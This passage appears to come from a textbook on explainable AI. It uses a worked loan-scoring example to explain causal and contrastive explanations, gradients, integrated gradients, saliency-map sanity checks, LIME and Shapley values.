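- AC3: X contains nothing superfluous. If X is a group of variables, no smaller part of the group meets AC1 and AC2.

For the rejected applicant, φ is "the score is below 0". The interventions are easy to carry out:

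| Intervention | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − 6 = −1 | Rejected |
| Set m to 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Approved |
| Lower d to 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Approved |
| Raise i to any higher value | 5 − 6 = −1 | Rejected |

The missed payment and the debt are therefore each an actual cause of the rejection. The two together are not a further cause, because AC3 rules out a pair when one member is enough. The income is not a cause, because it fails AC2.

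So far this gives the same results as asking what would have happened without each fact. The definition does better than that test when there is a backup cause. Suppose the lender also keeps a fraud list and rejects everyone on it without calculating a score, and the applicant is on the list by mistake. Without the listing, the program would have calculated a score of −1 and rejected the applicant anyway, so the listing seems to have made no difference.

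But the listing actually led to the rejection, since the program never calculated a score. AC2 allows for this. If we put in W the fact that the score check did not reject the applicant, and hold it fixed, removing the listing leads to approval, so the listing is the actual cause rather than the debt.

Miller's contrastive version replaces the single cause with a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. The first half is how things were, and the second is how they would have been for the foil. For a fact φ and a foil ψ, he requires the following:

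- X = x is all or part of an actual cause of φ.
- ψ is false in the actual case.
- In some possible case, X = y is all or part of an actual cause of ψ.
- The two halves have nothing in common, which is Lipton's difference condition.
- The pair is as large as these conditions allow.

For the bee and the fly, this gives ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩. For the rejected applicant, it gives ⟨m = 1, m = 0⟩ and ⟨d = 3, d = 1⟩, which are two good answers to the same question. (Other sufficiently low values of d would also do.)

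### Which facts may vary

The results depend on what counts as a variable, which the definition leaves open. The table above changes only facts about the applicant, but the lender would also have approved the loan without the ceiling on income. If the ceiling counts as a variable, it is an actual cause of the rejection, and the same is true of the pass mark.

Whoever chooses the variables can therefore keep the lender's own decisions out of the explanation without saying anything false. Räz makes a similar point about foils. If the question is which inputs would have led to approval from the same model, the answer can only be about how the applicant should have been different. It may be more appropriate to ask whether the lender should use a different model, so Räz thinks an open-ended question is sometimes better than a precise one.

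A sensible rule for the lender would be to test both its own settings and the applicant's data before deciding which causes to report. This is easy when the only settings are one ceiling and one pass mark. In a neural network with billions of parameters, people usually can't interpret a change to a single parameter, so someone has to group the parameters into larger parts before testing them.

### Choosing between true answers

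People rarely want to hear every cause. Miller cites an analysis that found over 20 events and 30 causes in a story about a fatal car accident only a few paragraphs long. His survey found that people select one or two causes, and that they do so in certain patterns.

People tend to explain an event by citing its abnormal causes. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but oxygen is there at every launch, so people cite the faulty seals. The cause people choose also depends on their point of view. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. They had to complete a sentence beginning "if only" as a member of his family might. When the story said that he had taken an unusual route home, they tended to wish that he hadn't. Participants who answered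 as a member of the teenager's family more often wished that the teenager had acted differently.

These patterns don't all give the same answer for the rejected applicant. If most applicants have debts and few have missed a payment, the missed payment is the abnormal cause. Another criterion is how consistently a cause has its effect when other circumstances change, and by that criterion the debt is the better answer. Lowering the debt to 10,000 leads to approval for anyone who earns at least 20,000, with or without a missed payment, whereas removing a missed payment cannot help anyone who owes more than 50,000.

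Hana Chockler and Halpern's formal measure of responsibility gives the debt and the missed payment the same score. It assigns a cause a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Here N is 0 for both, so each scores 1, the maximum.

The purpose of the person asking is a better guide. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) treats causes as things one could manipulate to bring about a change, so the relevant cause depends on what the person wants to change. An applicant who wants to contest the rejection should hear about the missed payment, because the record of it may be wrong. An applicant who accepts the record and hopes to borrow next year should hear about the debt, which they can still reduce. The ceiling is more useful to a developer who suspects that the formula treats high earners badly.

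Research on users supports this separation. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a bank of more than 50 questions that people ask about AI systems, collected in interviews with 20 designers. The bank puts "Why not a different prediction?" and "How could this case get a different prediction?" in separate categories. *GFGE* (2026) also notes that a developer, an expert in the field and an affected person may ask different questions about the same system.

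What the applicant already knows also matters. Halpern and Pearl require an explanation to include something the recipient was not sure of, and Miller keeps this requirement in his contrastive version. The applicant knows about the missed payment, so "You missed a payment" may explain nothing. The new information is that a missed payment doubles the weight of the debt. The formal theory allows this, because an explanation may include statements about the model's equations as well as facts about the case.

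However, the lender has its own goals. Miller notes that someone giving an explanation may be trying to persuade or win trust, while the person receiving it wants to understand. If a lender always reported whichever true cause sounded most like the customer's fault, its letters would still pass any check for truth. Reporting both causes would be a simple safeguard here, since there are only two.

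### Causes in the program and causes in the world

Debt lowers an applicant's score, but it may not cause people to default. Suppose that illness leads people both to borrow and to default, and that borrowing itself has no effect on default. Debt would still help predict default, so a lender might well include it in the formula. An applicant who paid off a debt would then get a higher score without becoming any more likely to repay the new loan.

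Miller makes the same distinction for his toy program. A spider is a spider because of its genes, and the genes also give it eight legs. The program works in the other direction, using the legs to choose the label. The legs are therefore a cause of the program's decision even though they don't make the animal a spider.

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that XAI needs to aim for the true causal model of the system. The paper sets out six questions: two about the data, two about how a model works, and two about single decisions. According to one theorem, the true structural causal model is enough to answer all six, given some standard assumptions. According to another, any model that differs from it in even one equation will get at least one answer wrong.

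This does not show that the rejected applicant needs such a model. The second theorem assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. It follows almost immediately that a wrong model gets at least one question wrong, but that need not be the question the applicant asked. Two people may disagree about whether borrowers' debt causes default or illness causes both, but they will agree that the score was −1 and would have been 2 without the missed payment.

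Karimi anticipates some of this by presenting the theorems as an ideal to approximate, accepting that causation can be formalised in other ways, and saying that the causal knowledge required depends on the person's objective. The weaker claim, that questions about why a model made a decision are causal, seems right. But for many of them the causal model is the program itself, whose equations are already written down. According to Karimi, research that traces the computations inside neural networks is exact causal discovery, though on a scale too large for people to follow.

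*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows why causal questions are easier to answer about a program than about the world. It distinguishes the true features of a person or object from the values given to the program. One can change those values at will, and the only causal knowledge needed is that the program's inputs cause its output.

They give an example with two inputs that always have the same value in the data, either 0 or 1 with equal frequency. The program outputs the first input and ignores the second. Someone who observes that the second input is 1 should expect an output of 1, because the first input must also be 1. If they instead *set* the second input to 1 and let the first vary as usual, the average output stays at ½. An explanation based on observation would wrongly credit the second input with some influence over the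 program.

### Where direct intervention stops working

Changing one input at a time can produce cases that never occur. Suppose a lender uses a neural network, and its form asks for both total debt and monthly repayments. An intervention that cuts the debt from 30,000 to 10,000 but leaves the repayments as they were may describe a borrower unlike anyone in the training data. The network will still produce an output, but nothing in its training made that output sensible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies this as a serious drawback of methods that intervene on inputs. (Shapley values are a way of dividing an output among the features.)

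Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts Janzing and colleagues with a risk-management group that prefers to let the other inputs change along with the one under study, as they do in the data. That avoids unrealistic borrowers but again gives credit to inputs the program doesn't use. For a single decision, the result of a direct intervention is at least true of the program, but it is misleading if people take it as a guide to how the program treats real applicants.

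Direct intervention also misses the effects a feature has through other features. The lender's formula doesn't use the applicant's sex, so changing the recorded sex would not affect the score. But if women in some town earn less than men and miss more payments as a result, sex does affect who gets a loan. An applicant who asks "Would you have approved me if I were a man?" may be asking about this indirect effect, which can't be determined from the program alone. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes real-world causal links between features, which requires someone to know what those links are.

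Advice on what to do next has the same limitation. Suppose the applicant sells the van they need for work and uses the money to reduce their debts to 10,000. The table of interventions gives a score of 3. But without the van their income also falls to 10,000, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1, the same as before. Karimi is right that such advice needs at least a rough causal model of the applicant's life.

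The choice between these approaches therefore depends on the question. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Hugh Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about attributions, finding that different approaches work better for a credit risk model and a problem in biological discovery. Level 2 questions are about why a model made its decision, so direct intervention is usually the right place to start.

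### Causes and reasons

A human loan officer might say, "I turned you down because people who miss payments are often careless with money." This gives the officer's reason, which is something the officer thought counted in favour of the decision. When a formula makes the decision, the explanation "Your missed payment doubled the weight of your debt" gives a cause, and it would be odd to ask whether the formula thought this counted in favour of refusing the loan.

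Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that XAI methods for opaque machine learning models supply causes, not reasons. Philosophers have two main kinds of theory about explaining a decision by the decision-maker's reasons. In the first, reasons are states of the decision-maker that cause or dispose it to act. Graff doubts that an opaque model's internal states could amount to regarding something as a reason. In the second, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. This makes sense only if the decision-maker has recognisable beliefs and concerns, which Graff argues these models lack. People who think they are hearing a system's reasons may therefore expect too much of it and rely on it too heavily.

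Graff is responding in part to Baum and colleagues. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that a person who takes responsibility for a decision needs an explanation of the system's recommendation, particularly when they disagree with it, and that reason explanations suit this purpose best. But causal explanations can meet much of this need, because the person can supply the reasons. If a loan officer learns that the missed payment was decisive, and knows that the payment was late because of a bank error, the officer has grounds to overrule the program.

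*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the related argument that human decisions are just as opaque as a computer's, so if a simple statement of reasons is enough from a person, it should be enough from an algorithm. One difference is that the loan officer can be held to a stated reason when the next applicant comes in, whereas a reason written by a separate explanation tool does not constrain the formula's later decisions.

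Sanneman and Shah's definition of level 2 can be read causally, although it mentions what a decision means in terms of the system's goals, which might seem to require reasons. The rover in the earlier example passed a grey rock because a red one had a higher net reward, 6 against 3. If the red rock's reward had been 4 points lower, the rover would have stopped at the grey one. The reward therefore passes the test for a cause, and the explanation doesn't assume that the rover wants to find water.

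Many classifiers get their parameters from a training procedure that reduces errors on past cases. If that goal is used only in training, it helps explain why the classifier has its parameters, but changing it after training would not alter how the finished classifier treats an applicant. "The system aims to predict defaults accurately" may fairly describe what its designers wanted, but it does not explain why the system refused one person a loan and not another.

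## Sensitivity of the decision to its inputs

Rerunning a model with one fact changed shows whether and how much that fact affected the result. For very small changes, one can calculate this sensitivity as a derivative from the model's equations. The derivative and the rerun can disagree completely, as they do for the rejected applicant's income.

### Derivatives and removals

The derivative ∂s/∂d is the rate at which the score s changes as the debt d changes and the other inputs stay the same. The full set of derivatives, one for each input, is the *gradient*. For the lender's formula, these are:

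- ∂s/∂i = 1 if i is below 5, and 0 if i is above 5
- ∂s/∂d = −(1 + m)
- ∂s/∂m = −d

The derivative with respect to m assumes that m can take any value from 0 to 1, although a real applicant either has missed a payment or hasn't. For the rejected applicant (i = 6, d = 3, m = 1), the three derivatives are 0, −2 and −3.

The other method is *perturbation*, which means changing or removing an input and running the model again. If F is the model, x is the applicant's data and x₋ⱼ is the same data without input j, the effect of input j is F(x) − F(x₋ⱼ). The model needs a value for every input, so removing one means replacing it with a neutral value, which is 0 in the lender's model.

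| Input | Derivative | Score without the input | Effect of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | −6 | +5 |
| Debt | −2 | 5 | −6 |
| Missed payment | −3 | 2 | −3 |

These effects are not additive. Removing both the debt and the missed payment raises the score by 6, not by 9, because a missed payment doesn't affect the score of someone without debts.

Both columns concern the score. The decision has no useful derivative, because no tiny change to any input would raise a score of −1 past the pass mark. Researchers therefore differentiate a score that the decision is based on, such as the score a classifier gives to its chosen label.

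Calculating a derivative requires the model's equations and parameters. For a neural network, backpropagation works backwards from the output and finds the derivatives for all the inputs in a single pass. Perturbation requires only a way to submit inputs and read outputs. As *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it works without access to gradients, so an outsider can use it on a company's secret model. But it takes a separate run for every change. Testing each pixel of a 224 by 224 photograph would take 50,176 runs, while testing it in patches of 16 by 16 pixels would take 196.

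Testing inputs one at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution* that a complete account of n parts of a network would take 2ⁿ runs, one for every possible combination.

### From derivatives to a saliency map

A photograph has too many inputs for a table, so researchers turn the derivatives into a picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Close to a particular image, they approximated the score for a class by a linear formula:

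S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b

Here I is the list of pixel values, b is a constant, and w contains one weight for each pixel value. The weights are the derivatives of the score at that image. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue) and so three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues made a new picture in which each pixel's brightness is the largest of its three derivatives, ignoring minus signs.

The result is a *saliency map*, which is bright where a small change to a pixel would change the score most. It doesn't show whether making the pixel lighter would raise or lower the score. The bright areas tended to lie on the object. A procedure based on the maps failed to locate the object in 46.4% of a contest's test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, although the network was never given any object's location.

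Perturbing the input can produce a similar map. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across each image and recorded how the network's output changed, a technique called *occlusion*. For a picture of a dog with a ball, the network's output was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face. The size of the square affects the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

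### Saturation

The applicant's income earned 5 points, but the derivative of the lender's score with respect to income is 0, only because that income is above the ceiling. Someone who saw only the gradient would wrongly conclude that income played no part in the score.

This problem is called *saturation*, and neural networks have it too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Many networks are built largely from ReLU units. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, even though x is the only input and the output would be 0 without it. (The function is the same as min(x, 1), so it is the lender's ceiling in another notation.)

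A common variant multiplies each derivative by the value of its input. That doesn't help the applicant, because 6 × 0 is still 0.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution was to choose a reference input x′ and average the derivatives along the straight line from there to the actual input x. The contribution of input j is then:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

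The variable α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. Suppose the lender's reference applicant has an income of 40,000, debts of 10,000 and no missed payment, which gives a score of 4 − 1 = 3. On the way from this applicant to the rejected one, i = 4 + 2α, d = 1 + 2α and m = α. The contributions are:

- **Income:** The derivative is 1 for the first half of the way, until i reaches 5, and 0 after that. Its average is ½ and income rises by 2, so the contribution is +1.
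- **Debt:** The derivative is −(1 + α), with an average of −1.5. Debt also rises by 2, so the contribution is −3.
- **Missed payment:** The derivative is −(1 + 2α), with an average of −2. The change in m is 1, so the contribution is −2.

The three add up to −4, which is the difference between the scores of −1 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness* and prove that it holds in general. Income now gets credit for the one point it added before it reached the ceiling.

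For a large network, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. It can then check that the contributions add up to the right total and use more points if they don't. The method needs the same access to the model as an ordinary gradient, but it requires a backward pass for each point.

The contributions depend on the choice of a straight line. Along that line, the debt contributes −3 and the missed payment −2. If the debt rose first and the missed payment came afterwards, their contributions would be −2 and −3. In the opposite order, they would be −4 and −1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with identical roles and values.

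### Choosing the reference

The contributions also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Ana and Ben are the two approved colleagues from the earlier example.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 4, d = 1, m = 0 | 3 | +1 | −3 | −2 | −4 |
| All inputs 0 | 0 | +5 | −4.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Ana (i = 6, d = 3, m = 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
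| Ben (i = 6, d = 2, m = 1) | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Each row is correct for its own comparison. The reference is the foil, so an applicant who asks "Why did Ana do better?" should get Ana's row. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a philosophical difference between plain and integrated gradients. Using a plain gradient means assuming that a single input has an explanation of its own, whereas integrated gradients can explain an input only relative to another.

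Often nobody has named a foil. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using a reference that scores close to zero and contains no information, such as an all-black image. A low score alone is not enough, because one can alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that it scores zero for "elephant", and contributions measured from that picture may reflect the alterations.

An input that has the same value in the reference always gets a contribution of exactly 0, as the debt does in Ana's row. With a black reference image, the black pixels in a photo of a black cat therefore get a contribution of 0, however much the network relies on them. Anyone who publishes such a map should say which reference they used and ideally show that another reasonable one gives a similar result.

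### Inputs that never occur

The applicant halfway along the line from the reference applicant to the rejected one has half a missed payment. The lender's formula works for this input, but with a neural network it raises the same doubts as the borrower whose debts and repayments didn't match.

This problem is easier to see with occlusion. In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), the task is to recognise handwritten digits, and a grey square on an empty background can look like a 0 or like part of an 8 or a 9. The square then adds evidence instead of removing it. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version that uses random pixels, which are less likely to resemble anything.

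For text, sensitivity can be tested by deleting a word or replacing it, and the results can differ. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that gradients measure sensitivity to much smaller changes than people have in mind, and that perturbation methods use replacement inputs from outside the training data. One remedy for the second problem is to include masked text in training, so that the model has seen gaps before anyone uses them to test it.

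### Do the maps depend on the network?

A saliency map that highlights a dog's face looks convincing whether or not the network used the face. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests of whether a map depends on the network at all.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports two tests. The first replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output down to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's outputs should change. The second shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The first test covered Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and both covered small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

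| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score for each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Derivatives for a late layer of the network, which give a coarse map | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to 0 on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the two maps above | Failed |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | Derivatives multiplied by pixel values | Mixed |

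The mixed result depended on how the maps were compared. After several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, a person could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map. The pixel ranking also stayed similar if the signs of the values were ignored, but with signs included, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost at once. The bird remained visible because these methods multiply by the input image, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the original.

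Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output, so a map's plausible appearance is poor evidence that it explains anything.

### The dispute over the tests

The first test had already appeared in a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected in *A Note about* that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black reference, these pixels get a contribution of 0 for any network, so two maps will agree on most pixels even if the networks differ.

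When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized, roughly the same as between two maps that amounted to the same digit multiplied by different random numbers. When they kept the signs, it dropped to 0. This shows that integrated gradients do depend on the network. It doesn't help someone who sees a bird in the picture either way, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that the numbers needed to be displayed better.

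Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and an untrained one may both respond to it, and similar maps then don't indicate a flaw in the method. They built images from pairs of photographs, for example an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the test before, passed it with these images, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for an untrained one.

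Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further problems with the randomisation test. First, a map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it never resembles the earlier map, so the test favours plain gradients, which are noisy. Second, randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, and a truthful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation, but the test penalises this similarity. In their occlusion tests, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test.

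The tests therefore support a narrower conclusion than the original one. If two networks rely on different parts of an image and a method produces the same map for both, the map can't explain either network's answer. But a map that differs between the networks may still be noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise treats passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one of them only to complement other evidence.

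### Results for newer models

Recent studies still reach different verdicts depending on the comparison they use. Plain gradient maps are often noisy, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes, and SmoothGrad averages them over many slightly altered copies of the image. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested SmoothGrad on a network that recognises crop diseases. When the final layer was given random weights, SmoothGrad's maps had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were randomised too. *FedXCrop* concludes that much of the SmoothGrad map reflects simple image structure. Some of the similarity after randomising only the final layer may be legitimate, by Binder and colleagues' argument, because the lower layers were intact.

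*qZACH-ViT* (2026) ran the test on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. Of the methods compared, integrated gradients changed most. Another map had a similarity of 0.963 to the original by one measure, but its top tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, about what chance would give. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations instead of the finished maps, and can distinguish trained networks from random ones even where the maps look alike.

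Larger models don't reliably produce better maps. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) applied five explanation methods to 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million parameters. They measured how well the maps matched regions that people had marked, such as infected areas in chest X-rays, and in most comparisons the larger networks did no better. Some networks predicted well even though their maps lay almost entirely outside the marked regions. The maps may have been wrong, or the networks may have used something else in the image, and this kind of score doesn't show which.

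Language models pose extra difficulties. Their inputs are *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and they write an answer one token at a time. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise in the gradients can build up over these steps. In *DMDIntel* (2026), integrated gradients picked out openly offensive words in hate speech but tended to miss the surrounding words that supplied context.

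Arora and colleagues describe gradients as a quick but sometimes unreliable way to estimate what actually intervening on parts inside a language model would do. Their method learns which parts to keep by repeatedly intervening on the others. It scored 5.6 on a public benchmark, against 1.95 for the runner-up. These results suggest using gradients to find candidate parts quickly, then changing the most promising ones and rerunning the model.

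### Which why-questions a sensitivity answers

We can answer "Why didn't my higher salary help?" with the derivative. To answer "Did you take my salary into account at all?", we remove salary and find that it contributed 5 points. To answer "Why did I score 4 points less than your reference applicant?", we use integrated gradients.

Sensitivities also help expose inputs that affect a decision but shouldn't. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, and found that the name "Charles" pushed it toward classifying a question as yes/no. The scientist who suspects that the lighting caused the rover's software to mislabel the rock can brighten the picture and see whether the label changes.

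But a contribution does not show what would happen without the input. The missed payment contributed −2 relative to the reference applicant, yet removing it raises the score by 3. The contributions also don't reveal how the inputs work together. Suppose another lender uses this formula:

s = min(i, 5) − 1.5d − 2m + 0.5

This lender gives the rejected applicant −1 and the reference applicant 3, as before. Integrated gradients give the same contributions of +1, −3 and −2. But this lender subtracts a fixed 2 points for a missed payment, so it would be false to tell the applicant, "Your missed payment doubled the weight of your debt." Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

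A saliency map is also limited because its inputs are pixels. It can show the scientist that the label depended on the left side of the rock, but not whether the colour or the texture there mattered, which is what the scientist wanted to know.

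## Features and concepts that contributed to the decision

Three well-known methods are meant to explain a decision in terms people can use, such as the colour of a rock or a missed payment. LIME fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour near one input. Shapley values divide a score among the features. TCAV tests how a model responds to a concept that someone has defined with examples.

### Raw inputs and nameable properties

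*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) treats explaining a decision as a problem of translation. A network works with pixel values and internal numbers, while people think in concepts such as "curly" or "striped". A heat map shows which pixels mattered, but the reader has to work out which concepts they represent. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, gives a medical example. A map may highlight the T-wave, a bump in the trace of each heartbeat, without showing whether the network responded to the bump's height, shape or timing.

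A useful feature is one that the person receiving the explanation understands and that someone can vary to see how the model responds, even if the model itself doesn't use it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a text classifier may turn words into long lists of numbers, but an explanation can still show which words mattered. For photographs, they use *superpixels*, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They also want explanations to be short, because people can't take in hundreds of weighted features.

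The choice of features limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so a list of image patches cannot explain the label.

### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". *Model-agnostic* means that the method only needs to submit inputs to the model and read the outputs. It has four steps:

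1. Describe the input as a list of features that are present, such as the words in an email.
2. Make many altered copies by removing random features, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear formula with at most K features to the model's outputs, so that the weighted sum of squared errors is as small as possible.

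The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. A positive coefficient means that the feature's presence raises the output near this input.

For the lender, "removing" a fact can mean replacing it with the reference applicant's value (an income of 40,000, debts of 10,000 and no missed payment). Three facts give only eight combinations, so LIME can use all of them without random sampling. Here D² is the number of replaced facts, and σ is set so that each replacement halves the weight.

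| Facts kept from the rejected applicant | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payment | 5 − 6 = −1 | 1 |
| Income, debt | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Income, missed payment | 5 − 2 = 3 | 1/2 |
| Debt, missed payment | 4 − 6 = −2 | 1/2 |
| Income | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1/4 |
| Debt | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1/4 |
| Missed payment | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1/4 |
| None | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1/8 |

The best linear formula starts at 3.9, adds 1 for the applicant's income, and subtracts 3.3 for the debt and 2.3 for the missed payment. With K = 2, LIME would leave out the income, whose coefficient is the smallest in absolute value.

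The formula gives the rejected applicant a score of about −0.8, although the true score is −1. A linear formula cannot express that the missed payment doubles the debt, so its coefficients are a compromise between the eight cases. They also depend on σ. The coefficients for the debt and the missed payment are −3.8 and −2.8 if each replacement cuts the weight to a tenth, and −3 and −2 if all eight cases count equally. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fit badly if the model is far from linear even near the input, and suggest telling the user how good the fit is.

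Even a rough formula can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, the words most important to the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

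### Shapley values

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its players when some players are worth more in combination. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method SHAP on this idea, with features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. The contribution of feature j is:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

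The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain j. There are n features in all, and |S| is the number in S. In the lender's case, v(S) is the score when the features in S have the rejected applicant's values and the others have the reference applicant's values. The table above lists all eight of these scores.

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the other features, and 1/6 when it contains one of them. The contributions are:

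- **Income:** (4 − 3)/3 + (2 − 1)/6 + (3 − 2)/6 + (−1 + 2)/3 = +1
- **Debt:** (1 − 3)/3 + (2 − 4)/6 + (−2 − 2)/6 + (−1 − 3)/3 = −3
- **Missed payment:** (2 − 3)/3 + (3 − 4)/6 + (−2 − 1)/6 + (−1 − 2)/3 = −2

They add up to −4, the difference between the scores of −1 and 3, and they match the results from integrated gradients.

The higher debt alone lowers the reference applicant's score by 2 points, and the missed payment alone lowers it by 1, but together they lower it by 5. The extra 2 points come only from the combination, and the Shapley formula gives half of them to each feature. This is a reasonable way to divide a joint effect, but the resulting attributions don't show that there was one, and neither do those from integrated gradients.

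Lundberg and Lee base their case for Shapley values on three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the contributions, added to the starting value, give exactly the model's output. LIME's score of −0.8 violates this property. *Missingness* means that an absent feature contributes nothing. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's contribution does not fall. They prove that only Shapley values have all three properties among explanations that add contributions to a starting value.

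"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" also introduces Kernel SHAP, which weights the cases in LIME's regression so that it produces Shapley values. With three features, the six mixed cases get equal weight, and the formula must match the scores of the two real applicants exactly. The resulting Shapley values are +1, −3 and −2.

A form with 20 questions has more than a million combinations of questions. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), calculating exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast in every case. Kernel SHAP therefore usually works from a sample of the combinations.

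### What replaces a missing fact

SHAP usually compares a person with an average over many people, which requires choosing how to average. Both common versions hold some of the person's facts fixed. The *conditional* version averages over people who share those facts. The *interventional* version sets those facts and lets the others vary as they do in the whole population. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional average but simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional average.

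In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a program receives two identical inputs and ignores the second. An output of 1 is ½ above average. The interventional version assigns the whole ½ to the first input. The conditional version assigns ¼ to each input, because either one is enough to predict the output.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) confirms that only the interventional version guarantees a contribution of zero for an input the model never uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen v, so the theorem can't determine which version to use. The interventional version, like direct intervention in general, usually suits a level 2 question better.

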